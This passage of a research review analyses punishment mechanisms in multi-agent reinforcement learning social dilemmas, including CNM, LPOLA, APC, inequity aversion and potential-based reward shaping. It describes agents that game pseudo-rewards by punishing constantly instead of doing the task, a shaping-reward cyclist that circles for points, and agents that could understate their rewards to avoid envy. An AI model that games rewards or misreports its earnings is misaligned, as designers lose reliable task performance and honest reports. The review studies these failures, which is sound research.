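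In the Sequential Snowdrift Game, four agents share an eight-by-eight grid with six piles of snow. When an agent clears a pile, all four gain 6 points, but the agent that cleared it loses 4. A selfish agent therefore gains 2 points by clearing a pile, though it would gain 6 if another agent cleared it. Each cleared pile adds 20 points to the group's total, so the most a group can earn is 120.

Sequential Stag-Hunt also has four agents on an eight-by-eight grid. An agent can catch a hare alone for 1 point. Catching a stag takes at least two agents, who split 10 points. Each agent leaves the game after one successful hunt, so four agents that hunt hares can earn 4 points in total, while two pairs that each catch a stag earn 20.

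Foraging is based on the berry game of Köster and colleagues and has 12 agents on a ten-by-ten grid. Common agents eat berries worth 3 points. Special agents can also eat forbidden berries worth 4 points, but eating one permanently lowers the value of common berries to 1 point. The group is worse off once it has eaten three more common berries. Poisonous berries in Köster and colleagues' game mainly harmed the agent that ate them, but Foraging is a social dilemma because the harm falls on everyone who eats common berries.

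### The methods compared

Tang and colleagues compared their own method, APC, with seven others. The independent learners use advantage actor-critic, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, and each maximises its own reward. LOLA agents account for how their partner learns. SI agents earn a bonus for influencing what others do, as in the work of Jaques and colleagues. D3C agents mix their rewards with those of others to make the group more efficient. All four kinds can also punish others, but earn no extra reward for doing so.

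The remaining three methods centre on punishment. CNM and LPOLA reward agents for punishing others. The third, RL Punish, gives each agent one network for the task and another for choosing whom to punish, and trains both to maximise the group's environment reward.

The score is the collective environment reward, excluding fines and pseudo-rewards, so a low score means the agents did the task badly. Tang and colleagues trained every method five times with different random seeds and plotted the average score over training, with the standard deviation. They give exact scores only for APC and two reduced versions of it, so readers can only estimate the gap between LPOLA and the independent learners from the plots.

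### What the agents did

| Game | Independent learners | CNM | LPOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | Take coins of either colour | Punish every action and do not learn to collect coins | Take coins of either colour |
| Snowdrift | Leave many piles for others to clear | Leave many piles for others to clear | Earn less than independent learners |
| Stag-Hunt | Hunt hares | Hunt hares | Earn less than independent learners |
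| Foraging | Special agents eat forbidden berries | Special agents eat forbidden berries | Earn less than independent learners |

Tang and colleagues describe several of the weaker methods together, so some of these entries are based on a general remark about "other baselines."

As the table shows, neither design made agents neglect the task in every game. CNM agents behaved like ordinary selfish learners in three of the four games. They did not solve the dilemma, but they kept hunting hares and eating berries. LPOLA agents kept collecting coins. Tang and colleagues report neglect in four of the eight cases, which suggests that a reward for punishing is not enough on its own to make agents neglect a task.

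SI agents also learned from a pseudo-reward, which they received for influencing others. They still learned to clear snow, although more slowly than APC agents. An added reward therefore does not always make agents neglect these tasks, so something more specific about CNM and LPOLA must explain the neglect.

### A score of zero in the Coin Game

The CNM failure may not count as crowding out, because independent learners also score about 0 in this game. According to *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), which introduced LOLA, two agents that greedily take every coin earn 0 points in expectation. Taking a coin of the agent's own colour adds 1 point to the group's total, while taking one of its partner's colour lowers the total by 1, because the agent gains 1 and the partner loses 2. With equal numbers of red and blue coins, these changes cancel out.

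Two agents that never touch a coin also score 0, so the collective score is the same whether a pair collects every coin or only punishes. Tang and colleagues' statement that CNM agents did not learn to collect coins must therefore come from watching the agents or counting the coins they collected. The statement is good evidence of neglect, but it does not show that the group lost reward compared with independent learners, who took coins of either colour and gained nothing overall.

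The other three games are a better test, because selfish agents earn something in them. In Stag-Hunt, every successful hunter earns at least 1 point. If the independent learners mostly caught hares, as Tang and colleagues describe, they earned at most about 4 points per episode. A group that earned less than this must have included agents that caught nothing, even though catching a hare requires no cooperation. In Snowdrift, LPOLA groups must have cleared fewer piles than selfish agents, which already left many for others to clear. These results fit the definition of crowding out, provided the two kinds of learner were otherwise alike.

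### How two CNM agents could come to punish everything

Tang and colleagues state that both CNM agents ended up optimising only the pseudo-reward, but they do not explain how the classifiers came to approve every punishment. The design of Vinitsky and colleagues suggests a loop that could produce this result. The account below is an inference, because nobody has reported the classifiers' outputs in this game.

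Suppose the agents already punish more than half the time in every situation. With the plain-average loss, an ideal classifier outputs the actual rate of punishment, so its output is above 0.5 everywhere and every punishment earns a bonus. The agents then punish more, the record contains more punishment, and the outputs rise towards 1. An agent that refrains from punishing just loses bonuses. This is the bandwagon that Du and colleagues describe, with no behaviour left that the group approves of.

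With the balanced loss, the same agents would receive a different signal. In this example, two situations are equally common:

| Situation | Actual rate of punishment | Output with plain average | Output with balanced loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| B | 80% | 0.80 | 0.63 |

The balanced loss compares each rate with the average of 70 per cent, so an agent would lose reward by punishing in situation A. The agents should settle on punishing in some situations and holding back in others, even if the choice is arbitrary. If they punished equally often in both situations, the output would be 0.5, the border between a bonus and a penalty. The balanced loss would push the outputs to 1 only if the agents almost never held back, because there would be no examples of restraint to learn from.

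The balanced loss would also need changes to work in the Coin Game. For every 100 steps, Vinitsky and colleagues sample 1,024 opportunities that did not lead to a punishment, but the Coin Game's two agents have at most 200 opportunities of any kind in that many steps. Tang and colleagues do not say which loss they used, but universal punishment is much easier to explain if they used the plain average.

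The plain average would also discourage punishment early in training. An untrained agent choosing at random among six actions (four moves, standing still and punishing) would punish only one time in six. The classifier would learn that the group rarely punishes, so every punishment would lose reward and the agents would stop punishing. The punishment rate has to rise above one half before the classifier learns to reward punishment. It could do so if agents choose whether to punish separately from where to move, since an untrained agent would then punish about half the time. An untrained classifier might also label many punishments as approved by chance, and the agents might learn from these bonuses before the classifier improved.

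A pair is also unusually easy to tip. If one agent always punishes and its partner punishes a share $x$ of the time, the rate in the public record is

$$\frac{1+x}{2},$$

which is at least one half whatever the partner does. One persistent punisher is therefore enough to make the classifiers approve, if they cannot tell which agent's view they are looking at. In a group of 16, as in Allelopathic Harvest, eight agents would have to do the same. This would explain why CNM agents punished everything only in the game with two players.

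The classifier may also be unable to see the offence in the Coin Game. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier needs a visible cue, and in their games a free-rider turns grey. An agent in the Coin Game stays red or blue whatever it collects, and the stolen coin vanishes at once. A classifier that sees a single frame would have little to distinguish a thief from an honest collector. It could learn how often agents punish overall, but not whom they ought to punish, so punishment would tend towards all or nothing.

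### Could punishing have earned more than coins?

Once the classifiers approve everything, whether an agent should still collect coins depends on the size of the bonus. On a five-by-five grid with walls, a randomly placed coin is a little over three steps away on average. An agent whose partner only punishes has all the coins to itself, so it could earn about 0.3 points per step. If punishing takes one step and carries no penalty for the punisher, a bonus above 0.3 makes constant punishment the better choice.

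Vinitsky and colleagues used a bonus of 0.2 in one game and 1.0 in the other. At 0.2, an agent in the Coin Game would earn more by collecting coins than by punishing. At 1.0, it would have to find a coin on every step to match the reward from punishing. The same bonus of 1.0 did not lead agents to neglect the task in Clean Up, partly because they had fewer chances to earn it. The beam needed time to recharge, a target had to be within three squares, and an agent that was hit twice left the game for a while. On a tiny grid with no recharging, an agent might earn the bonus on every step.

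This calculation assumes that an agent gives up its move when it punishes, as in Vinitsky and colleagues' games. Tang and colleagues do not say whether this is true in CNM. If agents could punish and move at the same time, ignoring the coins would not have earned them more reward, and it would be more likely that they collected none because they had not learned to.

### Why LPOLA agents might have avoided predictable work

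Tang and colleagues attribute LPOLA agents' neglect of the environment reward to interference from the pseudo-rewards. If the method followed the design of Schmid and colleagues, fining cannot have been more lucrative than working for all of the agents, because each fine that one agent collects is a loss for another. Imposing a fine also takes no time in that design, so agents could do it without working less.

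Agents may also have neglected the task because they were under pressure to be unpredictable, the same pressure that upset cooperation in the two-player calculation earlier. An LPOLA agent collects a fine when it correctly predicts its partner's next action, which in a grid game is usually a step in some direction. An agent walking straight towards a pile of snow is easy to predict, so its partner can fine it at every step. Wandering at random makes an agent much harder to fine, but it gets little done that way.

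We can estimate how much reward an agent might lose by working predictably. Suppose it has five actions, four moves and standing still, and one partner tries to guess which it will take. The partner is right one time in five if the agent acts at random, and every time if its route is fully predictable. An agent that works predictably therefore loses an extra four fifths of the fine per step, on average. Tang and colleagues do not report the fines for LPOLA, so the table uses the fines they set for APC in the same games.

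| Game | Fine | Extra loss per predictable step | Reward for finishing | Steps before the loss exceeds the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 1.1 | 0.88 | 1 (any coin) | 2 |
| Snowdrift | 2.1 | 1.68 | 2 (clearing a pile) | 2 |
| Stag-Hunt | 0.4 | 0.32 | 1 (hare) | 4 |
| Foraging | 0.7 | 0.56 | 3 (common berry) | 6 |

Two random squares on an eight-by-eight grid are on average just over five steps apart, so an agent in Snowdrift or Stag-Hunt could easily lose more on the way than it gained on arrival. An agent can reduce the loss by varying its route. If it has to go both up and right, it can mix the two directions so that the partner guesses correctly only half the time. This lowers the extra loss from 0.8 to 0.3 of the fine, and in Snowdrift the agent could then walk three steps before the trip stopped being worthwhile. If several partners can fine it at once, the losses multiply.

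This is also an inference, and evidence from the Coin Game counts against it. By the same estimate, LPOLA agents should have stopped heading for coins after a couple of steps, yet Tang and colleagues describe them, along with other baselines, as collecting coins selfishly. However, agents that wander at random also pick up coins of both colours and score 0 on average, which weakens this evidence. Counting the coins collected per episode would show whether LPOLA agents collected as many as independent learners.

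Schmid and colleagues' agents did not have this problem, perhaps because their games gave a punisher so little information. The agents had two task actions and could not see where a partner was heading. They also explored less as training went on, which may have kept them from discovering that they could profit from fining cooperators. An agent trained by policy gradients usually keeps some randomness in its actions, so it has more chances to discover this.

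Stag-Hunt gives agents another reason to put off the task. An agent that catches a hare earns 1 point and leaves, so it can no longer fine anyone. Suppose an agent that is still playing gains 0.1 points more per step from fines than it loses to them. In ten more steps it would gain as much as the hare is worth, and it could still catch the hare later. But another agent must be losing those points, and that agent would do best to hunt quickly and leave. The gain from waiting could therefore explain why some agents delayed, but not why a whole group caught so little.

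### Groups that neglected the task without any bonus

Tests by Tang and colleagues suggest that punishing the wrong actions can stop agents from working even when punishers earn no reward for it. In one reduced version of their method, APC, they replaced the trained network that identifies defection with an untrained one. Agents then punished each other for more or less arbitrary actions. A rule triggered each punishment, which also reduced the punisher's own reward, so the agents had no pseudo-reward to pursue.

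| Game | Full APC | APC with an untrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 24.6 | 0.01 |
| Snowdrift | 119.6 | 31.8 |
| Stag-Hunt | 19.0 | 0.014 |
| Foraging | 439.3 | 60.6 |

The Coin Game score is uninformative for the reason given above, but the Stag-Hunt score is very low. Four agents that each caught a hare would earn 4 points, whereas these groups earned the equivalent of one hare in about 70 episodes. The fines could explain this, because a hunter loses 1.2 points, more than the hare is worth, if all three other agents see it and fine it in full. In Snowdrift, the groups cleared the equivalent of fewer than two of the six piles.

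An LPOLA agent can likewise fine any action, including the ones its partner needs for the task. The fines may make the partner stop working, even if it has little incentive to fine others itself. Tang and colleagues describe agents neglecting environmental rewards, which suggests distraction, where the punisher stops pursuing the task. Their data fit deterrence equally well, where fines stop the target from doing the task. The distinction matters to a designer because a smaller bonus should reduce distraction, but agents that fine one another for useful work would keep suppressing it as long as they had any reason to impose the fines.

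Agents can also perform worse than independent learners for reasons unrelated to punishment. D3C does not reward agents for punishing others, yet it also did worse than independent learners in Foraging, although it performed well in the other three games. Tang and colleagues don't explain why. LPOLA's poor result in Foraging might have the same cause, so of LPOLA's three failures, this one is the weakest evidence against the pseudo-reward.

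The size of LPOLA's action space may also explain why agents seemed to neglect the task. An agent chooses a task action and, at the same time, an action to penalise. With five task actions and one partner, it has 30 combinations, counting the option to penalise nothing. If it names an action for each of three partners, it has 1,080, and with the 11 partners in Foraging it would have about 1.8 billion. Schmid and colleagues matched agents in random pairs to keep the number down. Tang and colleagues do not describe how they handled it. Even 30 actions are several times as many as an independent learner has to explore, and slow learning could be mistaken for neglect. A run with the fine set to zero would keep the larger action space and remove the pseudo-reward, but Tang and colleagues did not report one.

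Language models also misdirect punishment, again without a bonus. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports a public goods game in which four players could pay to punish one another after seeing what each had contributed. People in such experiments tend to punish free-riders, and cooperation rises, but the models tended to punish the largest contributors. The slope of punishment received against contribution was 0.62 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.54 at 7 billion and 0.41 at 14 billion. Where this pattern was strongest, it was already present in the first round, so the models were not retaliating. Punishment did not increase cooperation at any model size tested. These agents did not learn from rewards during the game, and the study does not cover crowding out, but it does show that agents can punish useful behaviour when they have no financial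 reason to punish.

### How much weight the comparison can bear

Tang and colleagues were testing their own method and included CNM and LPOLA for comparison, so they had less reason to tune those two carefully, and both need tuning. Vinitsky and colleagues tuned the bonus separately for each game and had to freeze the classifier to keep the group's return in Clean Up from collapsing. Tang and colleagues do not mention freezing the classifier. If they didn't freeze it, the Coin Game result may be a more extreme form of the same collapse.

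Schmid and colleagues' fines for LPOLA ranged from 2 points with two players to as many as 300 in their largest group, so a fine carried over from one game to another could easily be far too large or too small. Other methods in which agents reward or penalise each other share this weakness. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) tested LIO, in which each agent learns how much reward to give others. LIO agents cooperated well in a prisoner's dilemma but did worse when the researchers rescaled the game's payoffs, even though the temptation to defect was unchanged. The paper traces this to incentives whose size depends on the scale of the task reward. Kong and colleagues also found LIO hard to apply across their games, because someone has to set the scale of its rewards by hand.

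The failures would still matter if poor tuning caused them, because a designer who moves CNM or LPOLA to a new game has to choose a bonus or a fine without knowing the right value. Tang and colleagues' results show what may happen in that case, but not that the designs would fail at every setting.

Tang and colleagues cite Yaman and colleagues for CNM, which also leaves some doubt about what they ran. But Tang and colleagues' results are a further reason to think they meant the design of Vinitsky and colleagues, because individuals in Yaman and colleagues' model do not choose whether to sanction and so could not learn to punish every action.

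Five training runs are few for behaviour that can vary this much between runs. Metoyer's agents, for example, kept dropping the key in only some runs under the same settings. Tang and colleagues report that both CNM agents came to punish everything, but they don't report in how many of the five runs this happened. Nobody appears to have replicated the failure so far, and no other experiment with reinforcement learners seems to show that a group rewarded for punishing performs worse than one without that reward.

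## Can agents be made to punish without being rewarded for it?

Agents will punish without a bonus if a fixed rule makes them. Tang and colleagues' method, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation (APC), uses such a rule and reduces an agent's own reward each time it punishes. Groups using APC came close to the highest possible scores in Snowdrift and Stag-Hunt, where LPOLA agents did worse than independent learners. These scores show that punishment can work without a bonus, but not that agents would choose to punish when it lowers their own reward.

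### How APC identifies a defection

Each agent $i$ trains a network, the defection predictor, to find the actions of a partner $j$ that would most reduce agent $i$'s own reward. The network receives what agent $i$ sees and what everyone except $j$ is doing. It outputs a probability $\sigma(a)$ for each action $a$ open to $j$, and training maximises

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}\big[-r_i(a)\big] + \beta H(\sigma).$$

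Here $r_i(a)$ is agent $i$'s reward at that step if $j$ takes action $a$. The first term moves probability towards harmful actions. The second rewards entropy $H$, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The paper does not solve this for the best distribution, but it has a standard form:

$$\sigma(a) = \frac{e^{-r_i(a)/\beta}}{\sum_b e^{-r_i(b)/\beta}}.$$

An action counts as a defection if its probability is above $1/|A|$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. Suppose a partner in the Coin Game has five possible moves, and agent $i$ loses 2 points if the partner takes its coin. With $\beta = 1$, taking the coin gets a probability of 0.65 and the other four moves get 0.09 each, so only taking the coin is above $1/5$ and counts as a defection.

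More severe defections receive larger fines. Each defection receives a share of the full fine equal to the defection's probability divided by the highest probability of any action. Tang and colleagues tested this in a version of the public goods game with two small partial contributions, apparently of 0.1 and 0.2 points. Contributing nothing received the full fine, the partial contributions received 79 and 70 per cent of it, and a full contribution received none.

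This measure of severity is relative, which could cause mistakes. At many steps in a grid game, nothing a partner does affects agent $i$ immediately, so all five probabilities should be 0.20. If a small error raises one of them to 0.21, that action crosses the threshold and draws the full fine because it has the highest probability.

An extremely harmful option can also keep a moderately harmful one from counting as a defection. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the partner chooses between a harmless action and one that makes agent $i$ lose 1.1 points. The harmful action has a probability of 0.75 and counts as a defection. If the partner also had an action that made agent $i$ lose 3.4 points, the probability of the 1.1-point action would fall to 0.09, well below the new threshold of one third.

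The predictor also accounts for only the punisher's own reward at the current step. An action that took a point from one agent and gave every other agent two would count as a defection against the first agent. In Cleanup, an agent that eats instead of cleaning harms the others only later, when fewer apples grow, so the predictor would have little to learn from. Tang and colleagues did not test APC in Cleanup, and they acknowledge that their environments were fairly simple.

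Once the predictor has converged, they freeze it and train the agents' policies. Vinitsky and colleagues also had to freeze their CNM classifier. It learns from the group's punishments, so agents can change what it classifies as approved by punishing more. That risk is smaller with APC's predictor because it learns from lost reward, and more punishment does not make a harmless action harmful.

### Punishing less when it does not work

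APC agents do not punish every defection. Agent $i$ divides time into windows of equal length and records how often $j$ defects in each. A window counts as a failure if defection is above a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ and has not gone down, either compared with the previous window or by more than $\varepsilon$ compared with the earlier average. The probability of punishing a defection in window $m$ is then

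$$p_{ij} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of failures in windows } 1 \text{ to } m-1}{m-1}.$$

If four of the last ten windows were failures, for example, the agent punishes 60 per cent of defections. The first two windows never count as failures, so every agent begins by punishing every defection it sees.

Let $w_{ij}$ be the share of the full fine that agent $i$ imposes on $j$ at a given step, or 0 if it does not punish. With a full fine of $\delta$ and a full cost to the punisher of $c$, agent $i$ learns from

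$$r_i^{\text{tot}} = r_i - c\sum_{j\neq i} w_{ij} - \delta\sum_{j\neq i} w_{ji}.$$

Punishing can only lower this total, so an agent cannot gain by punishing more often. When nobody defects, both sums are zero and the agent learns from the task alone.

### How large the fine must be

In the five-player public goods game described earlier, an agent gains $4\delta - 0.4$ points by contributing, so the fine $\delta$ must exceed 0.1 for contributing to be worthwhile. Tang and colleagues leave the punisher's cost out of this calculation because the rule imposes it on an agent whether or not the agent contributes.

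In the experiments, agents cooperated fully at every cost of punishing only when the fine was at least 0.3 (the highest tested was 1.4). With a fine of 0.2, they did so only when the cost was 0.4 or less, although the cost should not have mattered. Tang and colleagues suggest that a high cost makes learning harder when the fine is a weak deterrent. This is plausible because, at a fine of 0.2, contributing is better by only 0.4 points per round, while an agent that punishes four free-riders at a cost of 0.5 each loses 2 points in the same round. That loss is unrelated to the agent's own contribution and can obscure the smaller difference.

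The adaptive probability may also have contributed. The calculation assumes that agents punish every defection in full. If they punish only a share $p$ of defections, contributing is better when $4p\delta > 0.4$, or $p > 0.1/\delta$.

| Full fine | Share of defections agents must punish |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 33% |
| 0.7 | 14% |

If defection fluctuates without a trend early in training, it will not decrease in about half of the windows, and $p$ will drop to about 50 per cent or lower. A fine of 0.2 would then no longer deter anyone, but a fine of 0.3 still could. A high cost that slowed learning would give $p$ more time to fall. Nobody has tested this explanation, but repeating the experiment with $p$ fixed at 1 would do so.

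### Which parts of APC matter

APC depends on its trained predictor. In the test described earlier, scores collapsed when Tang and colleagues replaced it with an untrained one. The relative measure of severity may explain why scores fell so far. An untrained network tends to give every action a similar probability, so many actions will be slightly above the threshold, and each will draw nearly the full fine.

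When all the agents used APC, fixing the adaptive probability $p$ at 1 lowered scores by less than 0.2 per cent in all four games. The drop was small because agents soon stopped defecting, which left little to punish.

The adaptive probability did matter against opponents that do not learn. In the public goods game and Stag-Hunt, Tang and colleagues paired an APC agent with opponents that always cooperated, always defected or acted at random. The agent spared the cooperators. It punished the defectors and the random players often at first, then less and less. When $p$ was fixed at 1, it kept giving up reward to punish opponents that would never change.

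However, an opponent could exploit this. If an agent defects at a constant rate, every window after the first two is a failure and $p$ falls to $1/(m-1)$. With the fine of 0.7 that Tang and colleagues used in the public goods game, the free-rider breaks even in window 8, when $p$ reaches one seventh, and profits in each later window, though it doesn't recover its earlier losses until about window 44. A simple learner is unlikely to keep defecting that long, but an agent that plans ahead might, and so might one whose owner programmed it never to contribute.

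### A rule in place of a choice

An APC agent's policy chooses only its actions in the game. The rule determines whether the agent punishes, and deducts from its reward when it does. APC therefore prevents agents from leaving punishment to others, but it does not solve the second-order free-rider problem, in which each agent would prefer to do so.

The evidence suggests that it matters whether agents can choose to punish. The independent learners that Tang and colleagues trained had that choice but did not punish effectively. RL Punish agents had it too, and they did not solve the dilemmas either. In the experiments of Dasgupta and Musolesi, no agent learned to punish when doing so meant a net loss of 3 points. But none of these agents had APC's predictor, so they may also have failed because they could not tell whom to punish. A direct test would give agents the trained predictor and let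 them decide whether to act on its output.

APC agents may still be able to avoid punishing free-riders by staying away from them. In games where agents see only part of the map, the rule applies only to partners in view. In Snowdrift, the punisher loses 2.1 points for a full punishment, slightly more than the 2 points it gains by clearing a pile of snow, so agents could learn to do this. The high scores suggest that it did not become common, perhaps because defection ended quickly, but it could be a problem on larger maps.

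The designer also has to set the fines. Tang and colleagues chose a fine for each game that cancelled what an agent could gain by defecting, and made the punisher lose the same amount. Choosing the fine takes the same knowledge of the game's payoffs as choosing a bonus. But an excessive bonus can draw agents away from the task, whereas an excessive fine did no harm in the public goods game. That should hold only while the predictor is accurate, because its mistakes do more harm when fines are larger.

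### What would make an agent choose to punish

Agents that can choose whether to punish will do so only if it leaves them better off. Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Punishment in Social Dilemma with Environmental Feedback*, worked out conditions under which it does, using a model with two populations. One plays a public goods game. Members of the other each watch one player and decide in advance whether to punish it if it defects. The environment also gives watchers a payoff that depends on what they decided and what the player did.

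They proved that, if the fine is large enough to deter defection, the populations always end up with every watcher punishing and every player cooperating when two conditions hold. First, the environment must treat watchers that punish better than those that don't, whatever the player does. Second, when the player defects, this advantage must exceed the cost of punishing.

These payoffs can all be negative. Suppose that a watcher facing a defector loses 1 point if it punishes and 4 if it does not, and that it loses another 2 for carrying out the punishment. It loses 3 points in total by punishing and 4 by holding back, so it has an incentive to punish even though it receives no reward for doing so. Under other conditions, Wang and colleagues found that the populations could cycle indefinitely or end in different states depending on where they started.

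### Envy as a motive

Inequity aversion creates a similar incentive by making it costly for an agent to be behind. Hughes and colleagues adapted it from a model of human behaviour. Let $e_i$ be a running total of agent $i$'s rewards in which older rewards count for less. In a group of $N$ agents, agent $i$ learns from

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j-e_i,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i-e_j,0).$$

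The first sum lowers the agent's reward when others are ahead of it, like envy, and the second lowers it when the agent is ahead of others, like guilt. The agent can reduce the first loss by earning more or by fining whoever is ahead.

In their experiments, an agent that fires the fining beam loses 1 point and its target loses 50. If one of five agents is ahead by $\Delta$ points and the other four are level, each of the four loses $1.25\Delta$ points per step through envy at $\alpha = 5$. If one of them fines the leader, it avoids this loss, but it loses 1 point for the shot and another 3.75 through envy because it is now 1 point behind the other three. Fining therefore benefits it at that step if the lead is more than 3.8 points.

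Envy is still a pseudo-reward, but it can only subtract from an agent's reward. Punishing can at most remove that loss, and an agent gains nothing by fining another agent that is not ahead of it.

Whether envy helps depends on whether the agents that are ahead are the ones harming the group. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and never grow back in an area that agents have stripped bare. Greedy agents get ahead quickly, and Hughes and colleagues found that one envious agent in a group of five could stop overharvesting by fining them. Each fine reduced the group's total reward by 51 points, the value of 51 apples. When the researchers delayed the loss of reward from envy, envious agents no longer policed the others effectively.

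In Cleanup, envy did not help. Fining free-riders makes waiting by the apples less attractive, but does not make cleaning more attractive. Guilt worked much better, and two agents in each group of five regularly cleaned. But selfish agents can exploit guilty ones, so most of the group had to have the guilt term.

Envy can also make an agent destructive. Hughes and colleagues put two agents in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The agent with fewer apples could press a button that removed all the apples its neighbour had not yet eaten. Selfish agents had no reason to press it, but envious agents pressed it even though they gained no apples and their neighbour had done nothing wrong.

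The problem is worse when agents differ in what they can earn. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If this prisoner betrays a cooperating partner, the betrayer serves five years and the partner three. An envious betrayer would then have a reason to punish the partner it had just exploited.

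They also trained ten agents in Harvest, half of which earned 1.5 points per apple and half 0.5. With inequity aversion, the low earners lost so much reward for being behind that they stopped moving and left the remaining apples to the high earners. These agents had no bonus for punishing, but the social term added to their reward still led them to abandon the task. Under a related method that penalises an agent for any imbalance between its own rewards and the group's average, the low earners kept moving but used their beams specifically on the high earners.

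Demir and colleagues reduced these problems by rescaling each agent's running total relative to its lowest and highest values so far. Agents then compared how well each was doing relative to its own past totals, and low earners stopped singling out high earners.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) notes that inequity aversion also requires every agent to know what all the others have earned. Demir and colleagues relaxed this requirement by letting agents share estimates when they meet, but that works only if agents report their rewards honestly, and an agent could avoid the others' envy by understating its own.

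### A norm chosen for the whole group

Yaman and colleagues, like APC, give agents no choice about whether to punish, but they use the group's shared table of payments between roles to determine whom to punish. They justify compulsory punishment by assuming a further norm that requires everyone to enforce the table. Dasgupta and Musolesi object that a model with this assumption cannot show whether agents would leave punishment to others or punish the wrong agents, and the objection applies equally to APC.

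Compulsory sanctions can enforce harmful behaviour as easily as useful behaviour. Yaman and colleagues say that the right table of sanctions could steer individuals towards any role. Their search avoids harmful norms only if someone can measure the group's average payoff and try many tables. A table that works in one environment may fail in another. For example, a norm that turns farmers into soldiers helps a settlement under attack but wastes labour in peacetime.

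The search does not always succeed. In one game, herders share a pasture and can graze greedily or considerately, and workers can help the grass grow back. Only 4 of 30 searches found a norm that kept the pasture productive in one version of this game, and only 7 of 30 did in another. The penalty of 0.2 points for each additional rule probably caused these failures. If two rules help only together, deleting one before the search has found the other raises the score, so the search may discard half of a good norm.

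### One agent that sets the fines

A group can also leave enforcement to a single regulator. In *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency*, by Cheang, José and Sichman, five players consume a shared resource that grows back more slowly when little of it is left. A sixth agent periodically sets a limit on consumption and a multiplier for the fine, and the environment automatically fines any player that exceeds the limit. Players give up no reward to punish others, so they cannot leave that burden to one another.

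The regulator's reward is the players' total reward since its last decision. Unlike an agent that earns a bonus for each punishment, it gains nothing from the fines themselves, so it has no reason to encourage offences. But the regulator must have the authority to fine everyone and be able to see what each player consumes, and if it sets a bad limit, the whole group suffers.

Cheang and colleagues ran each version ten times. Groups did better when the regulator acted more often. When it acted every 50 steps, consumption reached about 600,000 units per episode, roughly 80 per cent of what we calculate the resource could sustain. Consumption then dropped by a third around the 4,000th episode, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. When the regulator acted every 500 steps, or only twice per episode, consumption never rose as high.

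Higher fines also worked better, up to the largest multiplier tested. Letting the regulator choose the multiplier was not noticeably better than fixing it in advance, so in this experiment the regulator was useful mainly for setting the limit.

Language models that write rules for their own group also seem to prefer central enforcement. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed and proposed rules in 30 runs across three environments. They often proposed penalties, but always for the simulation or an overseer to impose. They never proposed that an agent give up some of its own reward to punish another, although an evolutionary search over rules did produce such a rule.

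## Can the reward be built so that it cannot displace the task?

APC gives agents no reward for punishing, but it also removes their choice of whether to punish. A designer who wants agents to choose can keep the reward and try to stop it from interfering with the task. One kind of added reward provably leaves the best behaviour unchanged, which also means it cannot get a selfish agent to punish. Other methods let the reward change what agents do but limit how much task reward they can lose.

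### A reward that cancels out around a loop

Adding reward in a form that leaves the best behaviour for the original task unchanged is known as policy-invariant shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do this for a single agent. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential. Whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the extra reward

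$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor the agent already uses. Every policy that is optimal with this reward is also optimal without it, and the reverse, whatever potentials the designer chooses. Ng and colleagues also showed that no other kind of added reward is safe in every environment. Any other kind may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task.

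Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on this paper, gives the example of a cyclist on a row of four places that leads to a goal. The cyclist loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. The cyclist then gains 2 points by moving forward and loses 1 by moving back, so it gains 1 point per round trip and earns the most by never reaching the goal. Suppose the designer instead gives the four places potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, with no discounting. A step forward still earns 3 extra points, but a step back loses 3 extra, so a round trip loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added anything.

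This problem has come up in practice. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards its goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around its starting point.

The same cancellation happens on any route. When we add up the extra rewards, each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

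$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The total depends only on where the agent starts, so the agent's actions cannot raise it. But if the episode ends after $T$ steps, the total also includes the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$. The designer should therefore set the potential to zero at the end of the episode, or an agent could gain reward by finishing in a state with a high potential.

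A flat bonus $b$ for each punishment is not a potential-based shaping reward. In a repeated public goods game, agents with no memory are in the same state every round, so the shaping reward is $\gamma\Phi(s)-\Phi(s)$ whether or not they punish, and no potential can make it equal $b$ when an agent punishes and 0 when it does not. In a grid game, a designer could set the potential to 1 while a rival is frozen and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, an agent would gain 1 point by freezing the rival and lose 1 when the rival thawed. Over ten freezes and thaws, the shaping reward would total 0, while a flat bonus of 1 per freeze would total 10.

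A flat bonus can still be harmless in a particular game. In the berry game, for example, the once-only mark limits how often agents can collect the bounty. But the theorem doesn't guarantee this, so the designer has to check each game.

### Why the selfish equilibria survive too

An agent's best policy in a group depends on what the others do, so the natural counterpart of an optimal policy is a Nash equilibrium. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based rewards leave a game's Nash equilibria unchanged, however many agents receive them. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, the extra reward changes an agent's total by $-\Phi(s_0)$ whichever policy it follows, so its best response stays the same.

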